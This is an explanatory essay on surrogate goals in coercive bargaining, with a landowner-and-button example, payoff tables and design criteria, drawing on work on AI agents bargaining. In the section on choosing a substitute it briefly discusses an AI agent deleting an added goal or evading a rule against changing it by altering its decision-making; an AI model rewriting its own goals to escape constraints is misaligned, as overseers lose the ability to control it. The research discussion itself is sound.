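# Surrogate goals in coercive bargaining: when a threat against a harmless substitute leaves both sides no worse off

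## What a surrogate goal is and what it is meant to do

A surrogate goal is a goal that a party adopts so that anyone who wants to threaten it will threaten something harmless. The idea belongs to the game theory of coercive bargaining, in which one party tries to get its way by threatening harm. A party with a surrogate goal minds some unimportant outcome, such as the pressing of a button, as much as it minds the losses that others would normally threaten it with. Threatening to press the button then gives a threatener the same leverage as threatening the real harm. If bargaining breaks down and the threatener carries out the threat, it presses the button instead of causing the real harm.

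### The button case

A landowner's neighbour demands his field and threatens to burn down his house if she doesn't get it. The landowner leaves the bargaining to an agent, whose decision is final.

Now suppose that before any of this the landowner had put up a button by the field gate, connected to nothing. He told the agent to treat a press of the button as exactly as bad as the loss of the house, and he let the neighbour see that the agent would do so. The neighbour can now demand the field and threaten to press the button instead of burning the house. Suppose that pressing it would be as bad for her as setting the fire, counting the risk of prison, perhaps because the button moves only after someone has fed the right sum in banknotes into a shredder beside it. Then the two threats are equally good for her, because carrying out either would be equally bad for her and the agent is as likely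 to give way to one as to the other.

The neighbour is the *threatener*, the party that announces it will cause harm unless the other side concedes. The *target* is the party that must concede or refuse. Often the target is two parties, a *principal* whose interests count (the landowner) and a *delegate* who bargains for the principal (the agent). The delegate can be a person, an AI system, or the principal's own later self after a change of values that the principal chose in advance. The *original goal* is what the principal cares about for its own sake, here the house. The *surrogate goal* is an added goal that is worthless to the principal, but the delegate takes threats against it as seriously as threats against the original goal. A threat to burn the house is an *original threat*, and a threat to press the button is a *surrogate threat*.

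In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe the same idea using letters. An AI agent holds an asset X on behalf of its principal. Another agent wants X and threatens to do Y, which would hurt the principal and which the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing. The principal picks an act Z that is harmless to the principal and as costly to the threatener as Y, and has the agent care equally about preventing Y and Z. In their example, Y is spending $100 on advertisements that disparage the principal's business, and Z is burning $100.

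The change can also be written as a sum. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good an agent considers it. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann replaces an agent's utility function U with U′ = U + V, where V puts a heavy penalty on the surrogate outcome. Because U is still part of the sum, the agent still wants whatever it wanted before, and it still reacts if someone ignores the surrogate and threatens the original goal.

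DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines a surrogate goal as a change to an agent's preferences that makes it "terminally" disprefer the substitute outcome, meaning as an end in itself. Without this change, a land agent who remembered that the button was connected to nothing would have little reason to give up a field over it. DiGiovanni adds that a wholesale change of preferences isn't strictly necessary, because what matters is how the target responds to threats. An agent that reliably responded to button threats as it would to arson threats would serve as well, even if it didn't care about the button itself.

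### Threats and other conflicts of interest

Surrogate goals work only on threats in a narrow sense, meaning acts that the threatener would do solely because the target dislikes them. The neighbour has no use for a burnt house and threatens arson because the landowner minds it, so if his agent minds something else as much, she can threaten that instead.

She wants the field for its own sake, so the button cannot help if she gives up on threats and simply moves her fence. She would still prefer the field however many harmless outcomes the landowner taught his agent to dread. Armed robbery contains both kinds of act. The robber would shoot the driver only to carry out his threat, so a surrogate could in principle replace the shooting, but he takes the goods because he wants them. A rough test is to ask whether the threatener would still do the act if the target were indifferent to it. If so,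 a surrogate goal cannot deflect it.

In many real cases, the threatener would also gain something from the threatened act itself. If the landowner's house blocks the neighbour's view, burning it gets her something that pressing the button does not, so the two threats are no longer equally attractive to her. The advertising example has a slight version of this problem, because the threatener wants the principal out of the local market. That suggests a competitor, who may well gain customers from advertisements against a rival. Oesterheld and colleagues rule this out by stipulating that the threatener has no other interest in the act. Anyone who applied the idea to an actual business dispute would have to check whether that was true.

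Threats also need to be distinguished from trade. A supplier who will not deliver until the customer pays also sets a condition, but she is withholding a benefit, and both sides gain if the deal goes through. Baumann finds it quite difficult to draw the line between threats and mutually beneficial trade, which matters for any delegate that is supposed to behave differently when someone threatens it.

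The definition applies whether or not the threatener is in the right. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who works on cooperation between AI systems, gave an example on the podcast AXRP. Someone demands $20 from an AI system that manages another person's money, and threatens to report that person's online bank account if the AI does not pay. The threatener may have a fair claim, for instance if the account holder promised the $20 and never paid it. Even then, the demand is backed by a threat, and the AI has to decide whether to pay.

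Some conflicts involve no announced harm. Two countries may each send an army to the same territory and end up in a war that neither wants. Oesterheld, also on AXRP, suggests that each country instead send one person with a flag, after telling the commission that decides the matter to treat a clash of flags as just as bad as a war. This resembles the button, but it requires both countries to change how they act. The landowner can put up his button alone, and if the neighbour ignores it, his position is unchanged. The dispute over the land remains in both cases.

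### What changes and what stays the same

The dispute over the field can end in four ways. The neighbour may make no threat, in which case the button has no effect. She may threaten and the agent may give in, and the landowner then loses his field, as he would have without the button. She may be bluffing and go home when the agent refuses, and the landowner then keeps everything, again as he would have without it. Or the agent may refuse and she may carry out the threat. The surrogate goal changes only this last outcome, because she shreds her banknotes and presses the button instead of burning down the house.

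A surrogate goal only removes the harm to the principal from threats that the threatener carries out. It is not meant to make threats rarer or the target more stubborn. Baumann says that an agent with a surrogate goal might still hand over resources, and that ideally it would respond to threats just as it did before the change. Extortion therefore still causes losses, and a malicious party could still use the proceeds to grow stronger. He thinks those problems need separate work, and that a surrogate goal can be combined with any other measure against extortion. The threatener also still wastes resources by carrying out a threat, at least when the substitute takes as many resources to threaten as the original, as when the neighbour loses her banknotes without getting the field.

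Removing one outcome in four matters because that outcome can occur even though neither side wants it. If both parties could foresee what the other would do, it would hardly ever happen, because the agent would concede to a neighbour who was certain to act, and the neighbour would not threaten an agent who was certain to refuse. Oesterheld explains why it happens anyway with the notion of an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no party can do better by changing its own strategy alone. His bank-account dispute has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the AI would pay and the other person makes the threat. In the other, the AI would refuse and the person makes no threat. Each is stable once everyone expects it, but nothing in the game settles which to expect. If the person threatens, expecting the AI to pay, and the AI refuses, expecting no threat, the bank account gets reported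 and nobody receives $20. This is the worst result in the game, and it can happen without either side being foolish.

As a remedy, the principal opens a dummy account that he does not care about and has the AI care about it as much as about the real one. He also tells the AI to refuse threats against the real account, a second commitment that affects the payoffs. The other person can still make threats, now against the dummy account, with the same prospects as before. If the AI refuses and the other person carries out the threat, the AI has failed badly by its own standards, but the principal has lost only an account he never used.

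Surrogate goals are meant to avoid the problems of simpler remedies. The landowner could bind his agent never to give in to threats. If the neighbour learned of this in time and believed it, she would leave him alone. But this leaves her worse off, so she has reason to bind herself first or adopt a policy of ignoring such bindings, and if neither backs down, the house burns. The landowner could instead pay her to go away, but agreeing on a price would renew the original quarrel. In the bank-account dispute, for example, one side might offer $5 and the other insist on at least $18. Oesterheld and colleagues claim that surrogate goals have two advantages over these remedies. They leave the threatener no worse off, and the principal need not work out beforehand whether a threat was likely or how it would have ended.

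Both advantages depend on the threatener believing that the surrogate goal is real. A neighbour who thinks the button is a trick will threaten the house instead, leaving the landowner roughly as well off as if he had never put the button up.

### Where the idea came from

According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a research list kept by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the centre in 2016. The centre works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann heard about the idea from Oesterheld in conversation, and in 2017 he wrote the first public account and gave the idea its name. His post was among the winners of a prize for new writing on AI alignment that Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) announced that autumn.

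In Baumann's example, an agent that wants money, but wants even more to stay alive, expects someone to say "pay me or I'll kill you". It therefore comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, so that extortionists can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening its life. He chose something so specific because such spheres don't occur by chance, so the new goal doesn't interfere with the agent's life when nobody is threatening it. He was more concerned with what he calls agential s-risks, meaning suffering on a vast scale that some agent causes deliberately, for instance by carrying out a threat. He doubted that people could change their own goals in this way and thought advanced AI systems were more likely to be able to use surrogate goals, partly because their designers could build them in from the start.

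Yudkowsky independently described nearly the same device in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page last updated in December 2017. He worried that if an AI system contained a full description of what humans value, a single error that reversed the sign of its goals would make it pursue whatever humans think worst. One patch is to have the system regard a worthless object, such as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it, as the worst possible outcome. After a sign error, the system would then fill the universe with these slips of paper. An extortionist would also threaten to make the slips rather than do something humans think is terrible. Yudkowsky rejected the patch because he thought the system would have a motive to delete the added goal. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later formalized the idea as one case of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents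 bargain that leaves nobody worse off, however they would have played.

### Human analogues

People have sometimes fought over substitutes. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and counting coup, a custom among Native American peoples of the Great Plains in which a warrior won honour by touching an armed enemy and getting away. He lists both as precedents with "important disanalogies", and several are easy to see. The losing champion usually dies, so single combat is less destructive than a battle but not harmless. His army also has to accept the result, although it is still at full strength and has good reason to reconsider. A coup brought the warrior prestige, so he had a motive for it apart from any concession the enemy might make.

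In a footnote, Baumann suggests a possible example: the fury people feel when someone burns a flag or a holy book. The flag could be seen as a surrogate for the country's actual success, though he calls this debatable and says it is presumably not a conscious decision. The resemblance is weak, because someone who burns a flag is seldom holding out for a concession, and there is little sign that countries whose citizens revere the flag face fewer ordinary threats. A symbol that people care about can just as easily give others another way to hurt them.

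These customs show that people can come to care intensely about an event that does little or no material damage. For the button to leave both sides no worse off, the agent must also give way to it exactly as often as he would have given way to the fire, even though his employer now loses nothing when he refuses and might prefer that he refuse more often. The neighbour must not threaten more often, or demand more, than she would if arson were her only threat. If the agent refuses more often, she loses by the arrangement and has reason to go back to threatening the house. The landowner may then lose more fields than he would have without the button.

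## Testing the swap with payoffs: why both commitments matter

The landowner's button makes a difference only if the neighbour threatens, his agent refuses, and she then carries out the threat. Its value therefore depends on how often people carry out threats that have already failed. It is odd that they ever do, since burning the house after the agent has refused won't get the neighbour the field and may send her to prison.

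### Why anyone carries out a threat

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models the situation as a game with two moves, starting after the threatener has made her demand. The target moves first. If the target gives in, the target loses R and the threatener gains R. If the target refuses, the threatener can carry out the threat, in which case the target loses T and she loses C, or she can walk away, which leaves both at zero. T is larger than R, since otherwise the target would have no reason to give in.

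The usual way to solve such a game is to start with the last move. If C is above zero, the threatener loses C by carrying out the threat and loses nothing by walking away, so she walks away. The target foresees this and refuses. This is the game's only *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, meaning the only pair of strategies in which each player does the best it can at every point where it might have to move. Because the threat isn't credible, the target keeps everything and there is no harm for a surrogate goal to remove.

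Surrogate goals are meant to deflect threats that leave the threatener worse off if carried out. The post *extortion and trade negotiations* calls a situation extortion only if carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than both not carrying it out and never having made it. The simplest theory therefore predicts that nobody will carry out these threats. People do carry them out, so the theory must be missing something.

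In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) separates threats to do what a person would want to do anyway, such as fighting back if attacked, from threats of an act that the threatener has no reason to perform either before or after the other side's move. A person making the second kind of threat still has a reason to bind herself to it beforehand, because if it works, she wins the concession without having to carry it out. Schelling calls this *commitment*. His simplest example is a house buyer who would pay up to $20,000 but makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would now rather lose the house than pay $19,000, and a seller who sees the bet has to take $16,000 or keep the house.

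The neighbour could similarly swear in front of the whole village that she will burn the house, so that backing down would be worse for her than setting the fire. Or she could hire someone whose pay depends on setting it and who bears none of the consequences. In either case, she would no longer prefer to go home after a refusal.

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. She can bind herself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that she loses if she backs down, leave the victim unsure what her rational choice would be, or seem irrational. Actually being irrational also works, as in Ellsberg's example of Hitler.

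Ellsberg's opening case needed very little commitment. Casselman retells it in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. In December 1958, a grey-haired woman in a New York bank wrote in a note to the teller that the glass in front of her held acid and that she would throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with money. About ninety customers were in the bank, and throwing the acid would have gained her nothing, but the teller still gave her $3,420. Outside she dropped the bag, and when someone picked it up and tried to return it, she ran away.

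The teller didn't have to think she would probably throw it. Ellsberg's rule is that a victim should comply if the chance of punishment is above a level he called the critical risk. In Casselman's illustration, complying costs the victim 20, resisting costs 100 if the threatener carries out the threat, and resisting costs nothing if she doesn't. The critical risk is therefore 20/100, or R/T in Baumann's notation. When the threatened harm is much larger than the demand, even a small chance of it makes compliance sensible.

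Baumann gets the same rule by changing one assumption. In his second version of the game, the threatener's payoff from carrying out the threat is a number that only she knows. It might be positive, for instance because she would gain a useful reputation. She carries out the threat if the number is zero or more, and the target gives in if R is less than the chance of that times T. If R is more, the target refuses and sometimes suffers the harm. Nobody has made a mistake in that case. The target took a reasonable gamble and lost. (Baumann introduced these private costs mainly to study which substitutes a threatener would accept.)

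Reputation can matter to the target too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a target who gives in may lose more than the sum demanded, because others may learn that the target pays. Likewise, a threatener who follows through may become more feared or may lose future trading partners. The essay suggests that these effects hurt the threatener more often than not. R and C should therefore include these consequences as well as the immediate loss.

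Anger is another source of commitment, and it needs no planning. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) studies it in a laboratory game. In one version, the first player can share, taking $7 and leaving the second player $13, or grab, taking $17 and leaving $3. After a grab, the second player can accept the $3 or punish, which leaves both with nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept, so the first player should grab. Some of the second players could send a message beforehand. Threats changed what the players expected, deterred first players from grabbing, and led to more punishment, although standard theory treats such messages as empty talk.

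Their explanation is that people who make a threat and expect it to work are more frustrated when the other player ignores it. In their model, frustration is the gap between what a player expected and the best that player can still get. Here it is 13 − 3 = 10. The player values each outcome at his own payoff minus θ × his frustration × the other player's payoff, where θ measures how prone he is to anger. Accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018.

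It is harder to say whether someone who thinks clearly could carry out a failed threat. The philosopher David Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence as rational, but his *Assure and Threaten* (1994) partly retracts that defence. Gauthier compares threats with assurances. A farmer who promises to help with his neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own has already had that help when he has to keep his word, so keeping it still leaves him better off than if he had never promised. A threat, by contrast, has to be carried out only after it has failed. In Gauthier's example, two farmers maintain a lane together. One proposes to stop helping, and the other threatens to let the lane fall apart. If the threat fails and he lets the lane go, he is worse off than if he had repaired it alone or never made the threat. Gauthier concludes that carrying out a single threat of this kind is normally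 irrational, and that a person who knows this cannot sincerely make one.

He makes an exception for policies. A firm that retaliates against every price cut may lose money on one retaliation and still do better than it would without the policy. The exception doesn't cover what he calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat once would harm the threatener more than the whole policy could ever benefit it.

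If Gauthier is right, a surrogate goal would do little against a clear-headed person making a single threat, because she wouldn't carry it out if the target refused. It could help against people who threaten habitually, get angry, have found a way to commit themselves to following through, or for some private reason don't mind doing so.

### When two commitments collide

The neighbour's commitment to her threat is not enough to get the house burned. If the agent knows about it and is free to decide, he gives up the field, because it is worth less than the house. As Schelling observes, the more certain a threatener is to carry out a threat after a refusal, the less likely she is to have to.

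The target can make commitments too. Schelling describes police officers who write a driver's licence number on a numbered ticket before they speak to the driver, so that no threat can persuade them to tear it up. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and lock. In both cases the target could no longer give the threatener what she wanted, so threatening was pointless. Hiring an agent can serve the same purpose if the agent's instructions are hard to change and the other side can see them.

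This works only if the threatener finds out in time. Schelling warns that if a target seems obstinate but fails to convince the threatener of it before she commits herself, both lose. He illustrates this with an imaginary society in which everyone regards the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever says them first wins the negotiation. But suppose two parties bargain by letter, and a commitment binds its author as soon as he signs it. Each may then sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving them stuck with incompatible demands when almost any compromise would have been better for both.

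Computers could do this faster. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out, and together they will have demanded 120% of the resource.

Game theorists compare such situations to *Chicken*, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma* treats blackmail as a case of it. In the post's example, the victim loses 2 and the blackmailer gains 1 if he gives in, while each loses 10 if he refuses and she punishes him. If she is certain to punish every refusal, she gains on average only if fewer than one victim in eleven refuses. She therefore has reason to find out what kind of victim she faces, and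 he has reason to look unyielding whether he is or not.

Better information would prevent most collisions, but it might not settle who should yield. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes two parties that can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and make no threat, but it seems just as plausible that she would commit first and the target would pay.

The harm can also occur without any commitment if the two sides misjudge each other, as in the bank-account dispute. An agent may refuse because it puts the chance of a fire at one in twenty when it is really one in two.

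After a refusal, both sides would like to call off the threat, but Schelling notes that they may still fail to do so. If the neighbour has staked her reputation on the threat, she can't ignore it, and each way of releasing her may favour a different side. The button removes the need for a last-minute settlement because the neighbour can keep her word by pressing it while the house stays standing.

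### The payoffs of a single threat

To see how much this is worth, let q be the chance that the target refuses a threat, and p the chance that the threatener carries out a refused threat. The harm therefore happens in a fraction qp of threats. R, T and C are as in Baumann's game, and c is the threatener's loss from pressing the button.

Without the button, the average payoffs per threat are

- landowner: −(1 − q)R − qpT
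- neighbour: (1 − q)R − qpC

Each line starts with the concession, which happens in a share 1 − q of cases, and ends with the carried-out threat. Refusals that the neighbour lets pass add nothing. If every threat moves to the button and nothing else changes, the payoffs become

- landowner: −(1 − q)R
- neighbour: (1 − q)R − qpc

The landowner gains qpT and the neighbour gains qp(C − c). He is better off whenever qp is above zero. She is no worse off as long as pressing the button costs her no more than burning the house (c ≤ C), and her payoff stays the same if the two costs are equal. If q or p is zero, neither of them gains anything, because the house is never burned when the agent always gives in or only meets bluffers.

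Suppose the field is worth 10 to each side, the house is worth 100 to the landowner, and carrying out either threat lowers the neighbour's payoff by 2. The agent refuses one threat in five (q = 0.2), and the neighbour carries out half of the threats he refuses (p = 0.5).

| What happens | Chance | Landowner, no button | Landowner, with button | Neighbour, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | 0.8 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
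| Agent refuses, neighbour goes home | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent refuses, neighbour goes ahead | 0.1 | −100 | 0 | −2 |
| Average per threat | | −18 | −8 | 7.8 |

The landowner's average loss falls from 18 to 8. The neighbour's gain stays at 7.8, so she has no reason to object. The landowner's remaining loss of 8 comes from the fields he still gives up.

In this example, an agent who knew the risk and was free to choose would always give in. The real chance of a fire after a refusal is 0.5, which is above the critical risk of 10/100, or 0.1. Refusing loses his employer 50 on average, and giving in loses 10. The refusals must therefore come from error or commitment. Some agents may underestimate the danger, and others may have binding instructions to refuse, which their employers gave them in the hope of discouraging threats.

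Even without a button, the landowner could reduce his loss to 10 per threat by giving in every time. But the neighbour would then get 10 from every threat instead of 7.8, and she and others might threaten more often. If threats became 1.8 times as frequent, his total loss would be as large as before.

Refusing every time is riskier. If the neighbour hears of this policy and stops making threats, the landowner loses nothing. If she threatens anyway and carries out half of the refused threats, he loses an average of 50 per threat. Refusing would have to prevent 64% of threats to be better than doing nothing, and 84% to be better than the button.

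If p is below the critical risk, the agent's refusals need no such explanation. At p = 0.05, he expects to lose 5 by refusing and 10 by giving in, so he refuses every threat. The house then burns after one threat in twenty on average, and the button saves the landowner an average of 5 per threat. The neighbour never gets a field, so if she keeps threatening, she has misjudged the agent or wants something else, such as a reputation.

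The gains must also offset the payoff lost in setting up the button. If setup takes 30 and each threat brings a gain of 10, the arrangement breaks even after three threats.

### What happens when a condition fails

These calculations assume that the neighbour uses the button for every threat, and that the swap doesn't change how often the agent refuses, how often the neighbour makes threats or carries them out, or how much she demands. The table shows what happens in the example when only one of these assumptions fails.

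| Change | Landowner | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | 7.8 |
| Agent refuses every button threat | 0 | −1 |
| Agent knows that she won't pay to press the button, and refuses | 0 | 0 |
| 2.25 times as many threats (per threat made before) | −18 | 17.55 |
| Demands of 22.5 instead of 10 | −18 | 17.8 |

If the agent refuses every button threat, the neighbour, who still presses the button half the time, loses 1 per threat. She does better threatening the house again, which brings her 7.8 and leaves the landowner 18 worse off. Even refusing three button threats in ten instead of two would be enough to send her back to the house, because the button would then bring her only 6.7.

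The neighbour's commitment also has to carry over to the button. Suppose the agent learns that she would never really feed her banknotes into the shredder. He would hate for her to press the button, but he knows she won't, so he refuses, nothing happens, and both get 0. She again does better by threatening the house, provided that her threats of arson are still believable.

Some commitments carry over to the button more easily than others. A reputation for keeping threats should carry over if the people whose opinion she cares about would count pressing the button as keeping her word. An oath to burn the house does not cover the button, so she would have to swear a new one. A man she has paid to start a fire would need new instructions.

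Anger may not carry over to the substitute at all. In the model that Dufwenberg and colleagues use, an angry player punishes because doing so lowers the other player's payoff. Suppose the second player's only alternative to accepting were to give up his $3 and press a button that left the first player with her $17. Accepting would be worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to him, as before, and pressing would be worth 0 − θ × 10 × 17, so pressing would be worse by 3 however angry he was. A neighbour who wanted to hurt the landowner would get no satisfaction from pressing a button that he doesn't care about, although she might get some from upsetting his agent. If she tends to carry out threats in a rage, the agent could reasonably doubt that she would press the button, and she could reasonably prefer to threaten a fire.

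The swap can also fail if the neighbour loses the wrong amount by pressing the button. If she lost 12 instead of 2, she would get 6.8 per threat and would be better off threatening the house. A smaller loss is better for her, but it may lead other people to make threats too. In the example, a threat is worth making as long as the person making it would lose less than 80 by carrying it out. Someone who would lose 90 by committing arson, perhaps because a conviction would harm her more, would leave the landowner alone until he put up a button that she would lose only 2 by pressing. Baumann mentions the law as one reason this could happen, since death threats are illegal and threatening to make a platinum sphere might not be.

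More threats mean more concessions, and the landowner's gain disappears once threats become 2.25 times as frequent. It also disappears if threats stay as frequent but demands rise from 10 to 22.5, or if frequency and demands both rise by a factor of 1.5. In all these cases the neighbour does very well, but the arrangement is no longer an improvement for both sides.

In general, threats can become up to 1 + qpT/((1 − q)R) times as frequent before the landowner is worse off. This limit depends heavily on q, the share of threats the agent refuses. If the agent had refused only one threat in twenty, the button would have saved the landowner 2.5 per threat, and about 26% more threats would have cancelled the gain. If the house had been worth 1,000 instead of 100, with q still at 0.2, threats could have become 13 times as frequent before he was worse off. This is why Baumann, who found that a surrogate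 can weaken the target's bargaining position, still thought it could be worthwhile when T is large.

A neighbour who was free to demand more must have had a reason for asking for only one field, probably that the agent would have refused more often if she had asked for two. If he responds to each possible demand as he did before, and her payoff from pressing the button is the same as from setting a fire, she faces the same choice as before and has no new reason to raise her demand. This argument can be generalised into a proof that doesn't require numbers for q and p. The argument fails if the prospect of a harmless ending makes either side bolder. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. It proposes that agents make conflict less harmful while committing to bargain as though it were still as harmful as before.

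The conditions also affect one another. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models people who can commit themselves because they lose something by conceding. How firmly they can commit depends on what the two sides demand. If real bargaining is like this, a larger demand could change q as well as R. The break-even demand of 22.5 assumes that the agent would still give in to four threats out of five, and he might not. More refusals would save the landowner some fields and reduce the neighbour's extra profit, so the figure is a rough guide to how much room the landowner has.

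### A checklist for a proposed surrogate

Anyone considering a surrogate goal can use the calculation to list what they need to find out. The first two items concern the situation before they adopt the surrogate, and the others compare threats against the surrogate with threats against the original goal.

1. Threateners sometimes carry out threats after a refusal, so qp is above zero, and the harm T is large enough to justify the trouble.
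2. The threatener wants the harm only as a means of pressure and gets nothing else out of it.
3. The threatener believes that the surrogate goal is real and uses it, and carrying out the surrogate threat does the principal no harm.
4. Carrying out the surrogate threat costs the threatener no more than carrying out the original one, and not so much less that it attracts new threats.
5. The target refuses surrogate threats as often as it refused original threats for the same demand.
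6. The threatener is as likely to carry out a refused surrogate threat, and the target knows it.
7. Threats do not become more frequent, and demands do not grow, by enough to use up the gain of qpT.

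## Choosing a harmless substitute that the threatener will use

Several items on this checklist depend on which substitute the landowner picks. For one quarrel with one predictable neighbour, almost any harmless outcome would do. It is harder to find one that causes his agent no trouble in ordinary life, that nobody can easily combine with arson, and that any threatener would find about as hard to threaten as arson.

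### An outcome that matters only under threat

An agent who minds a press of the button as much as the loss of the house has good reason to hire a night watchman for the gate, and the landowner would then be paying to protect something worthless. Baumann made his platinum sphere so specific to avoid this, and he suggests making it rarer still by fixing its temperature or giving it a complicated shape. The landowner has chosen badly if his agent spends time or money on the surrogate while nobody is threatening it.

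Oesterheld and colleagues use the burning of money as their surrogate, which is less exotic than a platinum sphere. An AI agent that always minded it might go out of its way to stop strangers from destroying banknotes, so they want the agent to care only when someone uses the burning as a threat. Baumann calls a goal of this kind *dormant*. The agent doesn't mind spheres or buttons until a threat triggers the goal, so it ignores accidental presses. If the agent fails to recognise a threat, though, it won't care about the button, and the neighbour will go back to arson. If it mistakes a tough business offer for a threat, it may give something away for no reason.

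Rarity also has a drawback, which led Yudkowsky to reject his slips of paper. If an event would happen only because someone used it as a threat, an agent that can change its own goals could protect itself by ceasing to mind the event. As a fix, Yudkowsky considers choosing something that would happen at least once anyway and giving it so little weight that the agent makes only a small effort to prevent it. A commenter under Baumann's post also preferred an event that occurs naturally and is easy to prevent, because the agent would then have a reason to keep the goal. But if the agent can prevent the event just as easily when the neighbour is trying to cause it, she has no leverage and will threaten the house instead.

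Baumann replied that deleting a surrogate goal might provoke punishment, since threateners could see this as an unfair way for the agent to improve its bargaining position. He also suggested a rule against changing that one goal. The commenter doubted that the rule would work, because the agent might evade it, for instance by changing how it makes decisions. This dispute matters most for agents that can rewrite themselves. A land agent working under a contract can't easily do so, and a rare or dormant surrogate seems the simpler choice for him.

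Baumann also proposes a bolder variant, in which the surrogate outcome is something the principal would welcome. Pressing the button might send the neighbour's money to the landowner's favourite hospital. Carrying out the threat would then do good, but the goal would have to be dormant when no one was making a threat, or the agent would try to stop donations to the hospital. Baumann thinks this version is particularly brittle. The landowner would also benefit from every refusal that led to a press, so he would be even more tempted to tell his agent to refuse.

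### Keeping the two harms apart

Baumann recommends a surrogate goal that is *orthogonal* to the original goal, meaning that harming one does not harm the other. If the landowner had told his agent to dread smoke over the farm, the neighbour could produce the smoke by burning down the house. Baumann's example of this mistake is a person afraid of being killed who adopts "prevent murder" as a surrogate goal, so that a death threat targets both goals.

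Even so, the neighbour could threaten both to press the button and to burn the house. Making the agent care more about the button than the house might not stop her, because she may want to make the largest threat she can. An all-or-nothing button is a poor choice here because, once she has threatened to press it, she can make the threat larger only by adding something else, most obviously the house.

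Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate harm that can grow without limit. If the agent minded a bigger platinum sphere more than a small one, a threatener who wanted more pressure could threaten to make a bigger one. The landowner could have his agent mind each banknote shredded. Burning money has the same advantage in the example of Oesterheld and colleagues, since a threatener who would have spent $200 on hostile advertisements instead of $100 can threaten to burn $200. The landowner should worry if threateners begin to threaten the fire as well as the button.

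However, an unlimited surrogate can give the threatener too much leverage. The house is worth 100 to the landowner, so that is the most he can lose to arson. If the neighbour could threaten the agent with a surrogate loss of 1,000, the critical risk for a field worth 10 would fall from one in ten to one in a hundred, and the agent would give in to much less believable threats. Baumann had in mind threats of suffering on an enormous scale, for which an unlimited surrogate makes more sense. For a house, the surrogate loss should probably not exceed the worst the neighbour could otherwise do.

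The threatened act may also have practical effects that its substitute lacks. A longer version of *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* gives the example of a man in a fight who claims to mind a light tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. Even if his opponent believed him, a punch might end the fight by knocking him unconscious, which a tap would not do. Similarly, a fire might drive the landowner out of the village and leave nobody to defend the field.

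### Breaking the tie

Suppose the landowner gets all this right and sets the shredder so that pressing the button leaves the neighbour exactly as well off as arson would. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that she is then indifferent between the two and might still threaten the house. If she chose by tossing a coin in the earlier example, the landowner would lose 13 per threat on average, halfway between his loss of 18 without the button and 8 with it.

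She has a reason to choose the button if she loses slightly less by pressing it than by carrying out the original threat. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict involving advanced AI proposes a surrogate with this advantage. Since the difference matters only when she carries out a refused threat, the button threat is never worse for her and sometimes better, which game theorists call *weak dominance*. If she loses 1.9 instead of 2 by pressing the button, she gets 7.81 per threat instead of 7.8.

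The discount also makes threats slightly more attractive. DiGiovanni expects demands to rise very slightly, in proportion to the discount, and therefore calls the arrangement an approximate safe Pareto improvement. A gain of 0.01 might not persuade a real neighbour to learn a new way of making threats. She may also doubt that the agent will respond properly to the button, so DiGiovanni suggests a larger discount to compensate for that risk.

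Discounts can also add up. The Effective Altruism Foundation warns that an agent that has adopted a surrogate goal cares about it, and so might protect it with a second surrogate, then a third. Threatening each new surrogate has to involve a smaller loss for the threatener than threatening the last. The person deterred from arson by a loss of 90 would still be deterred if using the button reduced her loss by 10%, to 81. But if the agent then protected that button with a second one that reduced her loss by another 10%, it would fall to about 73. That is below the break-even point of 80, so she would have a reason to start making threats.

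The landowner can instead make arson threats less rewarding. Oesterheld and colleagues mention committing the agent to give in slightly or much less often to threats against the original goal. Suppose the agent refuses a quarter of arson threats instead of a fifth, but refuses only a fifth of button threats. Arson threats now bring the neighbour 7.25, while button threats still bring her 7.8, so she prefers the button and is no worse off than she was originally. This fix is safe only if she notices the button. If she ignores it, perhaps out of incompetence, and keeps threatening the house, the landowner's average loss rises from 18 to 20, because the agent now refuses more of the threats that can hurt him.

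### Friendly, neutral and hostile surrogates

Baumann calls a surrogate goal *threatener-friendly* if it makes threats more attractive to the threatener, *threatener-hostile* if it makes them less attractive, and *threatener-neutral* if it leaves their attractiveness unchanged. He argues for staying as close to neutral as possible.

He objects that friendly surrogates help threateners gain resources, and that encouraging threats is bad for most people on average because threats waste resources overall.

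A hostile surrogate might seem better for the landowner, but it leaves the neighbour worse off, and she may punish him to discourage such moves. Baumann points out that the punishment would be aimed at the original goal. Before the landowner puts up a button that she would find useless, he cares about his house and not about buttons, so she has to threaten the house to stop him. The surrogate can't deflect that threat because it isn't in place yet.

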